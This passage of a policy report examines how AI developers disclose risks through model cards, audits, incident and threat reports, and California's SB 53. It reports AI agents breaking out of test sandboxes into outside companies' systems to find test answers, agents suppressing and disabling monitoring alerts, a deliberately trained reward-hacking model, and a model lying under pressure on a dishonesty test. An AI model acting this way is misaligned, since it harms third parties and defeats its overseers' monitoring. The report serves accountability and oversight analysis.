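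A longer report followed in June. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed a letter organized by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. They called the delay a breach of trust and criticized Google for refusing to confirm whether government testers had been involved (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested the model. It also acknowledged to reporters that AISI had received the model only after the March release, so AISI's tests could not have informed the decision to release it.

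Whether Google broke its summit commitments depends on their wording. They required it to report on its models and explain any government role in testing, but did not clearly require a report on the day of release. Critics complained about missing information, not a known flaw in Gemini. They got a longer document and some facts about testing, but neither Nolan nor PauseAI describes any change to the model.

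Other companies were also publishing less. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model, and Meta's model card for Llama 4 had about as little detail as Google's first one.

xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, with no card at all. Safety researchers at two rival companies objected in public. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the omission reckless, and Futurism's *Ring The Alarm* reported similar criticism from Boaz Barak of OpenAI. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, answered that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. The date on xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is August 20, six weeks after the release.

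Users had meanwhile found problems by trying the model. When asked for its opinion, Grok 4 sometimes searched for what Elon Musk, the company's founder, had said on the subject. When asked for its surname, it could pick up a viral meme from the internet and call itself "MechaHitler". Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported that xAI had changed the model's instructions and published the changes by July 17. The company took at most eight days to respond to this behavior and about six weeks to publish a card. Embarrassing answers are easy to share and fix, but the public has no similar way to notice that a test for biological weapons is missing.

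Some customers can also test a model themselves. In *Grok 4*, a catalog page for its cloud customers, Microsoft said its own evaluations had found Grok 4 less aligned than other models it offered, with a higher risk of harmful content. A firm choosing from that catalog could see the warning without reading xAI's model card.

The complaints may have had a lasting effect on xAI. It published model cards for Grok Code Fast 1 in August 2025, Grok 4 Fast in September and Grok 4.1 in November. *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes tests that the company ran before release. But xAI was also finalizing its safety framework in August, so it may have planned to publish cards anyway.

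### What developers correct after a review

A model card can also expose a broken commitment without making the developer meet it before release. xAI's framework set a limit of 50% for dishonest answers on MASK, a test of whether a model will lie under pressure. A week later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a rate of 71.9%. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical review, pointed out the breach, which xAI had not directly acknowledged. xAI argued that the result was not a serious concern because people would use the model for coding rather than as a general assistant, and that the model was weaker than Grok 4 in dangerous fields. The reviewer doubted the first argument because a coding model can also act on its own.

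In 2026, developers corrected some model cards within days. xAI dated its Grok 4.6 card August 12 and made substantive corrections to the results of four evaluations, including MASK and one on self-harm, on August 17, according to the changelog in the *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026). xAI did not state in the changelog whether an outside reader or its own staff found the errors. Anthropic went further when it quickly changed the hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5, because it altered the model's behavior as well as the text, but it is equally unclear what prompted that change.

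Software companies often credit people who report security flaws. If AI developers did the same for errors in their cards, researchers could count how many corrections came from outside and how many of those led to a change in the model.

### What a card cannot settle

Readers can find contradictions in a model card, but they often cannot check its results. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that the model answered 7% of the requests it should have refused in one mode, and 5% in another. The company chose the requests, kept them private and used another model to grade the answers. If it replaced a random half of the requests with ones so obviously dangerous that any model would refuse them, the 7% would fall to about 3.5% with no change in the model. A reader who saw only the new figure might think that xAI had improved its safeguards.

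Even honest test results may not show whether a model is dangerous. Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* describes an independent review of the biological risk tests for o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024. The reviewer praised OpenAI for publishing the tests, but they used multiple-choice questions as a proxy for the real danger. He could not tell from them whether the model met OpenAI's definition of high risk, and he doubted that OpenAI could either.

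An invented example shows why. Suppose experts think there is a 20% chance that a model could meaningfully help a novice make a weapon. Of the models that could help, 90% would pass a multiple-choice test of biology, but so would 70% of those that could not, because knowing facts is easier than guiding someone through laboratory work. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous becomes

*(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.7) ≈ 24%*

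The pass has barely changed the estimate. A fail would have changed it more, lowering it to about 8%. Outsiders could run a better test, such as a laboratory trial with novices, but few have the money or legal permission.

*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* explains that leading AI developers used to claim their models lacked dangerous biological capabilities, which its author thought their published tests did not support. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI now accept that their most powerful models might have such capabilities and rely on safeguards to prevent misuse. Outsiders can test some of these safeguards by trying to jailbreak the public product. They can't test whether a thief could steal the model weights, because nobody can lawfully attack a company's servers without its permission.

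### What an audit adds

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes third-party audits in which independent experts use non-public information to check developers' safety and security claims. The auditors would also compare each company's practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practices. They would look at misuse, unintended model behavior, security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI.

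Depending on the audit, the experts could interview staff and examine a model's internals, training records, the allocation of computing power and the minutes of safety decisions. They could therefore see models the company uses only internally and results it left out of a model's card. A few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. The company's board, and sometimes a regulator, would get the full report, and the public would get a summary.

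Some evidence already suggests that access helps. Brundage and colleagues cite tests by AISI and its US counterpart that found safety problems, which developers fixed before release. Other examples are the METR researcher's attack on Anthropic's internal monitoring and METR's review of the Hugging Face breach. But developers usually grant this access through private contracts and can influence when outsiders test, what they test and what they publish.

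Readers also need to know how thorough an audit was, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI. It corresponds to the best current practice, in which outsiders still take much of the company's information on trust and mainly assess one system. They want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon. At that level, auditors would see more non-public evidence, rely less on the company's statements and assess the organization as a whole. Auditors would take still less on trust at AAL-3, and at AAL-4 they could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody yet knows how to carry out audits at those two levels, so for now even a favorable audit leaves some possibility that the company has misled the auditor.

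Under the proposal, an audit finding would also lapse when the facts behind it changed. A developer may change a model or its filters a few days after the auditors leave, which could make a correct conclusion wrong. Auditors would return after a major release or a serious incident, and automated checks would be used to detect smaller changes in between.

### Can auditors stay independent?

The main objection to outside audits is that companies would choose and pay their auditors. An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. A company could also consult several auditors privately and publish only the most favorable report. Suppose an AI system has a serious flaw, and each auditor has a 30% chance of missing it. If the company has to publish the first report, the public has a 30% chance of being falsely reassured. If it can hire three auditors whose errors are independent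 and publish the most favorable report, that chance rises to 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Rules against bribery or pressure would not solve this problem, because it arises even when every auditor is honest.

Brundage and colleagues propose standard contracts that would prevent companies from shopping around for auditors, public disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry. They also propose a body to accredit auditors and punish bad ones, modeled on the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of public companies in the US. These measures address the right problems, but most would have to be created from scratch, and the researchers don't settle who else might pay for audits. Several of the proposal's many contributors work for organizations that evaluate AI systems and could benefit from more demand for audits, although this does not make their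 arguments wrong.

An independent auditor can still do a superficial job. *Saving Face* warned against treating audits as certificates of safety, because a company can improve the one number an auditor measures and neglect everything else, as Microsoft and Amazon may have neglected age. Letting auditors choose and change their own tests would make this harder. Raji and colleagues also recommend inspecting a company's internal processes, not just its results, and cite studies of tax audits in Australia and Malaysia in which companies became more compliant after auditors began doing this. Tax rules are much more precise than most AI safety frameworks, however, and an auditor has little to verify when a company promises only to keep risk "acceptable".

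Audits cost money and can delay a launch, so careful developers might volunteer for them while careless ones refuse, which would leave the most dangerous gaps unexamined. Buyers, insurers or lawmakers could counter this by requiring audits. The proposal also covers mainly models whose weights stay private, since developers of downloadable models cannot control what users do with the copies.

An audit report that only the board reads would put much less pressure on the company to fix any problems it finds. Gender Shades worked partly because the public could see which companies had failed and by how much. Like Buolamwini and Gebru, auditors could give the company a few weeks to respond and then publish their conclusion, favorable or not, with only the dangerous details removed.

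An oversight body could also test how well auditors find flaws. It could ask a developer to plant known flaws in a copy of its system, have auditors examine the copy without telling them what the flaws are, and publish how many each firm finds. A company looking for an easy audit would then have to hire a firm with a public record of missing flaws.

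## Incident reports and threat reports

Incident reports can help sooner than audits and outside reviews, in which someone has to find a flaw before anyone can fix it. A developer reporting an incident already knows what went wrong and often knows who could limit the damage, such as a vendor that needs to repair its software or a company that needs to change stolen passwords. A threat report can help as quickly when it describes an attacker who is still active.

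A report of a specific incident is also easier to act on. A customer who reads in a system card that a model too readily accepts claims of authorization has to work out what to do about it, while a company that learns that a model has its passwords only has to change them. Only a few people need to read such a warning, and they have a strong reason to act on it.

In several incidents that came to light in 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into outside companies' computers while being tested for hacking ability.

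### How OpenAI learned what its agents had done

On July 11 and 12, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported that the company had detected the intrusion that week, closed the flaw, replaced the affected credentials and informed law enforcement. Hugging Face did not yet know whose model was responsible.

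OpenAI did not initially know who the intruder was either. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the events from a talk that OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference. On July 16, OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI. On July 19, it discovered an attack on its own systems, and on July 20 it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials found in the investigation. Hugging Face had already canceled them because the intruder had used them. OpenAI realized only then that its own agents were the intruder. OpenAI (2026) announced this on July 21.

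OpenAI could have known much earlier. Its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explained in August that one of its teams had noticed in late May that agents were using an unauthorized message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know about the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several such warning signs.

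The public disclosure came about eight weeks after the team's observation. In May, OpenAI most needed a reliable way for one team to report an incident to another. It has since written clearer rules on who has to respond to a warning and who can stop a test. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

### How long disclosure took

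Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes break-ins by Claude models at three organizations, the earliest in April. Anthropic began reviewing its test records on July 23, found all three incidents by the next day and notified the organizations on July 27. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed the break-in.

Meta's incident became public through the press. In *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, Mann reported for The Information that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had entered another company's systems and changed them. Mann cited unnamed sources, but Meta confirmed the hack on August 5, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026).

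Google's disclosure followed a similar course. On September 18, Google confirmed a Wall Street Journal story about break-ins in May, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. All the Anthropic, Meta and Google incidents in the table below occurred in tests involving Irregular, an outside testing firm, on computers that had internet access by mistake. Irregular told every affected developer about the problem in late July, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

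In another case, an AI agent accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, on June 18, and the Australian government learned of it on September 10.

| Event | Discovery | Disclosure | First known response | Days from event to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents enter Hugging Face, July 11–12 | Hugging Face, July 13–16; OpenAI, July 19–20 | Hugging Face, July 16; OpenAI, July 21 | Hugging Face closes the flaw by July 16; OpenAI begins stopping tests on July 19 | 5 (Hugging Face), 10 (OpenAI) |
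| Claude models enter three organizations, from April | July 23–24 | Anthropic, July 30 | Anthropic stops its cyber tests on July 23 | 91–120 for the earliest |
| Meta model enters one company | Late July or earlier | The Information, then Meta on August 5 | A US senator writes to Meta on August 7 | – |
| Gemini enters three companies, May | Late July or earlier | The Wall Street Journal, then Google on September 18 | Google has the companies informed; Irregular changes its tests | 110–140 |
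| AI agent accesses Australian Medicare portal, June 18 | – | To the Australian government, September 10 | Hearing in Australia | 84 |

The ranges allow for events known only by month. In Anthropic's case, nearly all the delay came before anyone had noticed the problem. The company published the incidents six days after finding them. Publishing on the day it found them would have shortened the total wait for the earliest one by only 5% to 7%. Better monitoring would have saved far more time than a stricter reporting deadline.

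Google's delay was partly a choice. Even if Google first learned of its incidents from Irregular at the end of July, it waited 49 days to confirm them publicly, at least a third of the total delay. A deadline would have shortened the delay considerably.

### Separating the breach from the disclosures

Hugging Face and OpenAI published their posts five days apart, so some of their effects can be separated. Other responses to the break-in would have happened even if nobody had published anything. Hugging Face would still have repaired its systems, and OpenAI began stopping its tests two days before its announcement.

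Hugging Face's post was most useful to other possible victims. The company advised its users to replace their access tokens, and the security firm Elastic matched the published account to detection rules that its customers could switch on. Elastic, which sells the product, said its rules already covered this kind of behavior. The post therefore gave customers a reason to use protection they already had. Counting how many customers switched the rules on would help show whether the post reduced risk.

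Hugging Face also said that commercial AI models had refused to help it analyze the attack because their safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers. By July 21, OpenAI had admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access program for cyber defenders. The public complaint may have prompted this, though OpenAI also had good reason to help a company that its agents had just attacked.

The post does not seem to have made Anthropic look for similar incidents. An attack by an unknown intruder gave developers little reason to check their own tests. OpenAI's post then revealed that the attack had come from a test that was meant to be isolated. Two days later, Anthropic began a review to look for the same kind of failure, which it says was a response to OpenAI's disclosure.

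This is unusually good evidence that one company's disclosure changed another's conduct. The dates fit, the search matched the content of the disclosure, and Anthropic had little to gain by crediting a rival. The search also found break-ins that Anthropic, Irregular and at least two of the victims had missed. The Office of Rep. Casar later wrote that it saw nothing in Anthropic's answers to suggest that the company's own systems would ever have caught them.

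Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had known about the open internet connection before the review. The warning then spread privately, from Anthropic to Irregular on July 27 and from Irregular to the other developers in late July. OpenAI's post therefore probably led to a warning for Google and Meta within about ten days. Irregular then fixed the fault, which reduced the risk that models already under test would break into more companies. Of the AI disclosures discussed so far, this one has the clearest link to a near-term reduction in risk.

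Hugging Face may deserve part of the credit for OpenAI's disclosure, because OpenAI might have published later, or not at all, if its victim had kept quiet. By July 21 the public already knew that an AI agent had attacked Hugging Face, and Hugging Face knew whose agent it was, so OpenAI could not have expected to keep its involvement secret for long. Google's victims, by contrast, have not been publicly named, and Google confirmed its incidents only after a newspaper had reported them.

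The details that OpenAI published also helped with research, and Anthropic thanked the company for sharing them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company deliberately trained a model on 80 environments where it could earn rewards by cheating, then placed it in simulations based partly on the Hugging Face attack. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated outside companies. None of the public Claude models tested misbehaved to the same degree. The finding is more likely to influence how companies train later models than to make current ones safer.

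### Why OpenAI and Anthropic paused

OpenAI and Anthropic both suspended some training that summer, as Nolan (2026) reported, but disclosure seems to have mattered more to Anthropic's decision.

OpenAI paused for two weeks because of the breach and Astra's possible Critical status, and both reasons would have applied even if the breach had stayed secret. Public attention may have made the company more cautious about restarting, but OpenAI also said it needed the time to strengthen its research systems and test its safeguards.

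Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on the first day of its review. Without OpenAI's post, it probably would not have started the review and would have had no reason to stop the evaluations. Anthropic's own disclosure came a week later, too late to have caused this.

Anthropic also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, but the reason is harder to isolate. The company had just discovered three break-ins. On August 4, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic was also answering questions from Congress.

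Some of the precautions that Anthropic described in its August post began before the disclosures, so treating them all as responses to the incidents would overstate the effect of disclosure. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, as part of an effort that began that month.

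During the pause, Anthropic built a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks them before they take effect and alerts a person. It also asked every outside organization that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to keep test environments off the internet by default, check the isolation before each evaluation, tell the model which systems are off limits and monitor it continuously. Because the request went to all of these organizations, it could protect companies whose testers never read an incident report.

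Nobody has yet published a measure of how much these controls reduce break-ins. The fall in sandbox-breaking between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 does not show how well the stronger sandboxes hold.

### Questions from governments

US politicians reacted to the disclosures within days. Senator Blunt Rochester wrote to Meta on August 7, two days after the company confirmed its incident. In the letter, she rejected misconfiguration as an excuse and called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure obligations (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026). Meta's public confirmation clearly prompted the letter, but the people who spoke to The Information may deserve more credit for it than Meta.

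Casar first wrote to Anthropic on August 10, eleven days after the company's disclosure. His follow-up letter of September 2 relied heavily on what OpenAI had since published. He asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had seen unusual activity before July 23, because OpenAI had admitted that one of its teams saw warning signs in May. He also asked Anthropic for a technical report comparable in depth to the full one OpenAI had published, and whether it would hold back its largest training run, as OpenAI had done.

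OpenAI's detailed report made it harder for Anthropic to give a vague answer, but Anthropic had not released the logs that Casar requested. Casar pointed out that without them, nobody outside the company can check Anthropic's claim that its public safeguards would have blocked the behavior in all three incidents.

Axios reported that Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September, about two weeks after the technical report. The inquiry was about the breach, and Hawley knew from OpenAI's disclosures which company to question. Hugging Face could not have named OpenAI in its first post, though it could have done so after July 20.

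In Australia, the timing of notification probably determined how soon a hearing could take place. The Medicare portal was accessed on June 18, but there was no basis for questions about it until the government learned of the access 84 days later.

The US Federal Trade Commission's investigation of AI developers, which an official confirmed on September 30, began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, according to Axios. If that is correct, the disclosure cannot have prompted the investigation, though it may have changed what the investigators asked for.

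### What threat reports contain

Threat reports are less embarrassing to publish than incident reports because they mostly describe other people's misconduct. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), released in September, covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They fall into seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation (training a model on another model's output to copy that model's abilities).

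The cyber cases are very specific. In one, a group whose methods and targets are consistent with Russian state espionage used Claude against more than 20 organizations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic describes the group's targets and the stages at which it used AI, names its malware, and lists indicators of compromise, which are traces of an intruder such as file names and web addresses. Other cases involve suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters and, as CyberScoop reported, Chinese undergraduates who ran a workshop for developing attacks.

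Anthropic selected its most notable and novel cases, so the report does not show how common each type of misuse is. But a ministry that fears it was a target could search its network for the traces Anthropic lists.

### Have threat reports stopped any attacks?

It is hard to find good evidence that a published threat report led a recipient to block an attack. Anthropic says it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate, but that does not show that any of them stopped an operation that would otherwise have continued.

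In the best-documented response, Anthropic analyzed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, then updated its classifiers to detect the highest-risk users. This may well have reduced harm, but Anthropic could have done it without publishing its records.

In May 2026, Google announced that it had found an attack tool, probably built with AI, that criminals had intended for mass use. Gülen (2026) reported in *Google detects AI-assisted cyber exploit before mass attack* that Google thought early detection might have prevented the attack. Even if Google is right, this was a benefit of detecting the tool rather than of publishing a report.

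Several defenders may also describe the same attacker. In July 2026, Microsoft published a report on one of the methods the Russian-speaking group used against hotel guests. If a hotel blocked that method in October, it could have been acting on Microsoft's report, on Anthropic's, or on a private warning that preceded both.

Much of the technical detail may also be out of date by the time it is published. Anthropic's previous threat report came out in November 2025, so a case from December could have waited at least eight months for publication. The Russian-speaking group used AI to check whether security products had detected its tools and to rebuild any that had been detected, so indicators based on the old versions may not identify the new ones.

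Suppose, with invented figures, that an attacker replaces 20% of its tools each week. In a private warning sent after one week, 80% of the indicators, such as file names and web addresses, would still be valid. After 35 weeks, only 0.8³⁵, or about 0.04%, would be. The attacker's broader methods would change more slowly. If 2% became obsolete each week, about half would still be current after 35 weeks. Indicators are therefore worth sharing privately and at once, while a later public report is better suited to explaining methods.

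Allison-Hope and Wallace argue for reporting on a predictable schedule, so that information is available when people need to make decisions. They make a good case for this in corporate reporting generally, and it would help lawmakers and security teams plan. But developers need to report an attack in progress without waiting for the next quarterly edition.

Recipients could test whether the reports work by recording each time a published indicator matches something on their own systems, and whether they had already blocked the attacker. If a developer has to notify partners in batches, it could choose the order at random and compare how many attacks the early and late groups stop, but it should not delay a warning to run the experiment.

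### Help for attackers and trouble for the company

Attackers can learn from a threat report which of their operations the developer has noticed. The Russian-speaking group was already watching for signs of detection, so it might have learned little from the report. A less careful criminal could learn more, as could someone who had not thought of a method before reading about it.

Incident reports carry a similar risk if they describe a weakness before someone has fixed it. Hugging Face named the types of flaw the intruder had exploited only after closing those routes. Anthropic withheld most of its test transcripts to protect the organizations involved and planned to release one with light redactions. Withholding such details makes attacks less likely, but it makes the developer's account harder to check.

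Disclosure can also create legal problems. CNA explained in September that no general US law requires AI developers to reveal dangerous model behavior that has not yet caused concrete harm. But the Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that misrepresents the safety of its products, and prosecutors could argue that a company recklessly allowed an AI system to commit a crime. A detailed incident report might be evidence in either case. Concealing a known weakness can also be legally risky, but a company's lawyers may still prefer silence when there is no clear duty to report.

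Google gave a different reason for not announcing its incidents, saying there was no need because Gemini had stopped in each case and its safety checks had worked as intended. That is relevant to how alarming the model's behavior was, but it is a weaker reason for not disclosing the test, since the model had already entered three companies' systems by guessing a password or using credentials it found online.

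Companies can also disclose an incident without explaining much. In the NPR interview *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, Huo (2026) described Meta's statement as very brief and vague. OpenAI published far more, but it limited the independent review by METR and Redwood Research to events between July 7 and July 13, according to Fortune (2026). That period included the breach but not the warning signs in May or OpenAI's discovery of its own involvement.

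### When the first account changes

Publishing quickly also means publishing before the investigation is complete. On July 30, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. On August 31, it said they involved both. By then it had found that its models tended to reason away inconvenient evidence and were willing to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In a September follow-up, Anthropic added that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misalignment this severe.

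Anthropic also revised its count of break-ins, reporting a fourth after finding three in its first review. That report came after a researcher had resigned over safety concerns, though the timing does not show that the resignation prompted it.

The July account may have been too favorable, or Anthropic may have learned more afterward. The difference mattered because a developer that relied on the July account might have fixed its test network and left its training alone, while the August account gave it a reason to examine both.

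OpenAI's account also changed. In July, the company emphasized that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. In August, it added that another team had seen related activity in May. OpenAI had labeled the July findings preliminary, which was the right way to present uncertain findings as long as a fuller account followed.

OpenAI's short, incomplete disclosure in July was more useful than a complete one in late August would have been. If OpenAI had published nothing until August 26, Anthropic might have started its search 36 days later than it did. During those weeks its models could have broken into more companies, and the existing victims would still not have known about the break-ins.

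### Telling some people first

Private reporting informs only the people who can fix a particular fault. OpenAI reported the flaws in its internal software to the vendor and contacted the owners of accounts that its agents had accessed. Anthropic notified the organizations it could reach, as well as the public software registry through which one of its models had distributed a harmful package. TelecomTalk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test* quotes a Google statement saying that the company had made sure the three companies knew what had happened and had worked with its partner on changes to the tests.

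These private messages probably did most of what could be done for the known victims, but they could not reach people who did not yet know they had a problem. OpenAI had no reason to warn Anthropic privately about Irregular's tests, because OpenAI did not know the tests were faulty. Anthropic found the fault because it read a public post about a different fault.

Anthropic searched its own records after learning from that post that models had escaped from a test environment. OpenAI could have left out every technical detail of the flaw and still prompted the review. Those details were useful later, after there had been time for repairs, for hardening sandboxes and designing simulations.

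A developer that reports a flaw privately to a vendor should set a date for publishing it, because a vendor that faces no public pressure may be slow to release a repair. Suppose, for illustration, that attackers who already know about the flaw break into two companies a day. Publishing the details raises this to ten a day but forces the vendor to release a repair within ten days, so 100 companies suffer. If the developer tells only the vendor, two companies a day suffer until the repair is ready, so secrecy does less harm only if the vendor takes under 50 days.

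Developers could also report confidentially to a government office or an industry body. People can be more candid about near misses in confidential reports, and the office can compare incidents across companies that each see only their own. For instance, after two reports involving Irregular, the office could have warned the firm's other clients without naming anyone. In July 2026, Irregular was able to contact those clients itself, but a supplier in its position may have commercial reasons to hesitate.

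The office would have to pass warnings on quickly to be useful. If the office had spent two months studying OpenAI's report, Anthropic would have learned more from a short public post. Confidentiality could also give a company an excuse to tell the public nothing, as Google did for at least seven weeks. The office could discourage this by publishing how long each developer took to report and contain an incident, which would not help an attacker.

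## Laws that compel disclosure and what regulators do with it

California's Office of Emergency Services takes confidential incident reports from AI developers under Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws with overlapping requirements. These laws address some weaknesses of voluntary disclosure, such as late system cards and promises that companies can break without penalty. But they can lower risk only if someone uses the information, and officials have done little with it in public so far.

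### What a legal duty adds

A law can set a minimum that every developer has to publish, which makes omissions easier to notice. It can penalize a company for a false statement or a broken promise. It can also require a company to give officials information that it would not make public because rivals or attackers could use it.

The investigation that comes with a punishment may matter more than the size of the fine. The invented company from the discussion of safety frameworks would lose $30 million by adding a promised safeguard and $100 million if outsiders noticed that the safeguard was missing. If the chance of being noticed is 20%, the expected loss from breaking the promise is $20 million, so the company breaks it. A fine of $1 million, the most that SB 53 allows for one violation, raises the expected loss only to $20.2 million. If whistleblowers and subpoenas instead raise the chance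 of discovery to 35%, the expected loss is about $35 million and the company adds the safeguard.

### What developers must publish under SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to *frontier developers*, defined as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts toward the total. Most of the duties apply to *large frontier developers*, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, was above $500 million in the previous year.

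A large developer has to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company sets capability thresholds, how it chooses safeguards based on test results, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it protects unreleased model weights. It must also cover the risks of using models inside the company, including the risk that a model gets around the people and systems overseeing it. The company has to review the framework every year and publish the new text with a justification within 30 days of a material change.

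xAI removed its cybersecurity thresholds in August 2025 without explaining why. Under SB 53 it would have to give a reason, but it could still remove them. The law does not specify how dangerous a model must be before safeguards apply or how good the safeguards must be. A company could cover all ten subjects in vague sentences, and the state would struggle to prove that it had broken a promise to keep risk "acceptable".

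A frontier developer must also publish a report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic report lists facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how much outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains all this meets the requirement.

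This deadline addresses the late model cards of 2025. If SB 53 had applied to Grok 4, xAI would have had to publish its card on the day of release instead of six weeks later. Google would have had to describe the role of outside evaluators in Gemini 2.5 when it released the model. Google might have argued that its "experimental" release was exempt, because the law excludes giving a model to others mainly for development or evaluation, but that argument would be weak for a model open to everyone.

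The minimum is fairly low, however. A large developer has to summarize the assessments its own framework calls for, so a company that promises few tests will have few results to report. Companies therefore still have some incentive not to look for problems. The law also focuses on catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident has to involve a model that helps with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. A company can comply without publishing anything on bias, sycophancy or self-harm, or on how many people use its model.

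SB 53 lets companies redact the documents it requires them to publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years. That text doesn't help customers, but an investigator could later compare it with the public version. The law also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and forbids large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt.

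### What goes only to officials

Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. Officials may therefore learn about a risky model before its public release, earlier than they would from a system card published at launch. However, they receive only a summary, and the company decides how to assess the risk.

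Frontier developers must report a *critical safety incident* to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The first report needs only the date, why the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event involved internal use.

Incident reports filed under SB 53 are exempt from California's public records law. The state's Office of Emergency Services may pass them to the Legislature, the governor, federal officials or other state agencies. From January 1, 2027, it must also produce a yearly report with anonymized, aggregated information. SB 53 does not require the office to warn other developers, and an anonymized annual report could not warn them as quickly as OpenAI's public post did in July 2026.

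Employees may reveal what a company leaves out of its disclosures. SB 53 protects staff responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and normally share the reports with directors each quarter.

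An employee who sues over retaliation must first show that the disclosure contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have punished the employee anyway. These protections are strong but apply only to a small group. They do not cover a safety employee who goes to a newspaper, and an engineer who does not work on safety has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

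Only the attorney general can seek the act's fine of up to $1 million per violation, and only from a large developer. The act has no rule for counting violations. A developer that ignores a promised safeguard for ten days might have committed one violation or ten, so the counting method could matter more than the $1 million limit.

### Would the 2026 break-ins have counted?

SB 53 probably did not require developers to report most of the summer's break-ins. The law requires a report if a theft of model weights or a loss of control injures or kills someone, or if a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm. The OpenAI agents that entered Hugging Face did not cause physical injury or anything close to $1 billion in known damage.

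The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to undermine controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A hacking test is not designed to provoke deception, so the Hugging Face attack might qualify if the agents had deceived OpenAI and the added risk was large enough. An event OpenAI reported in October 2026 looks closer to the definition. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI had found that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The company first judges whether such an event is reportable, and officials could never learn of it if the company applied a stricter reading of "materially".

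A broader definition would have mattered least for the companies that were already candid. OpenAI went public one day after it realized what its agents had done, and Anthropic six days after it found its incidents, both within a 15-day deadline. Google seems to have taken about seven weeks, so under that deadline officials would have heard roughly a month earlier.

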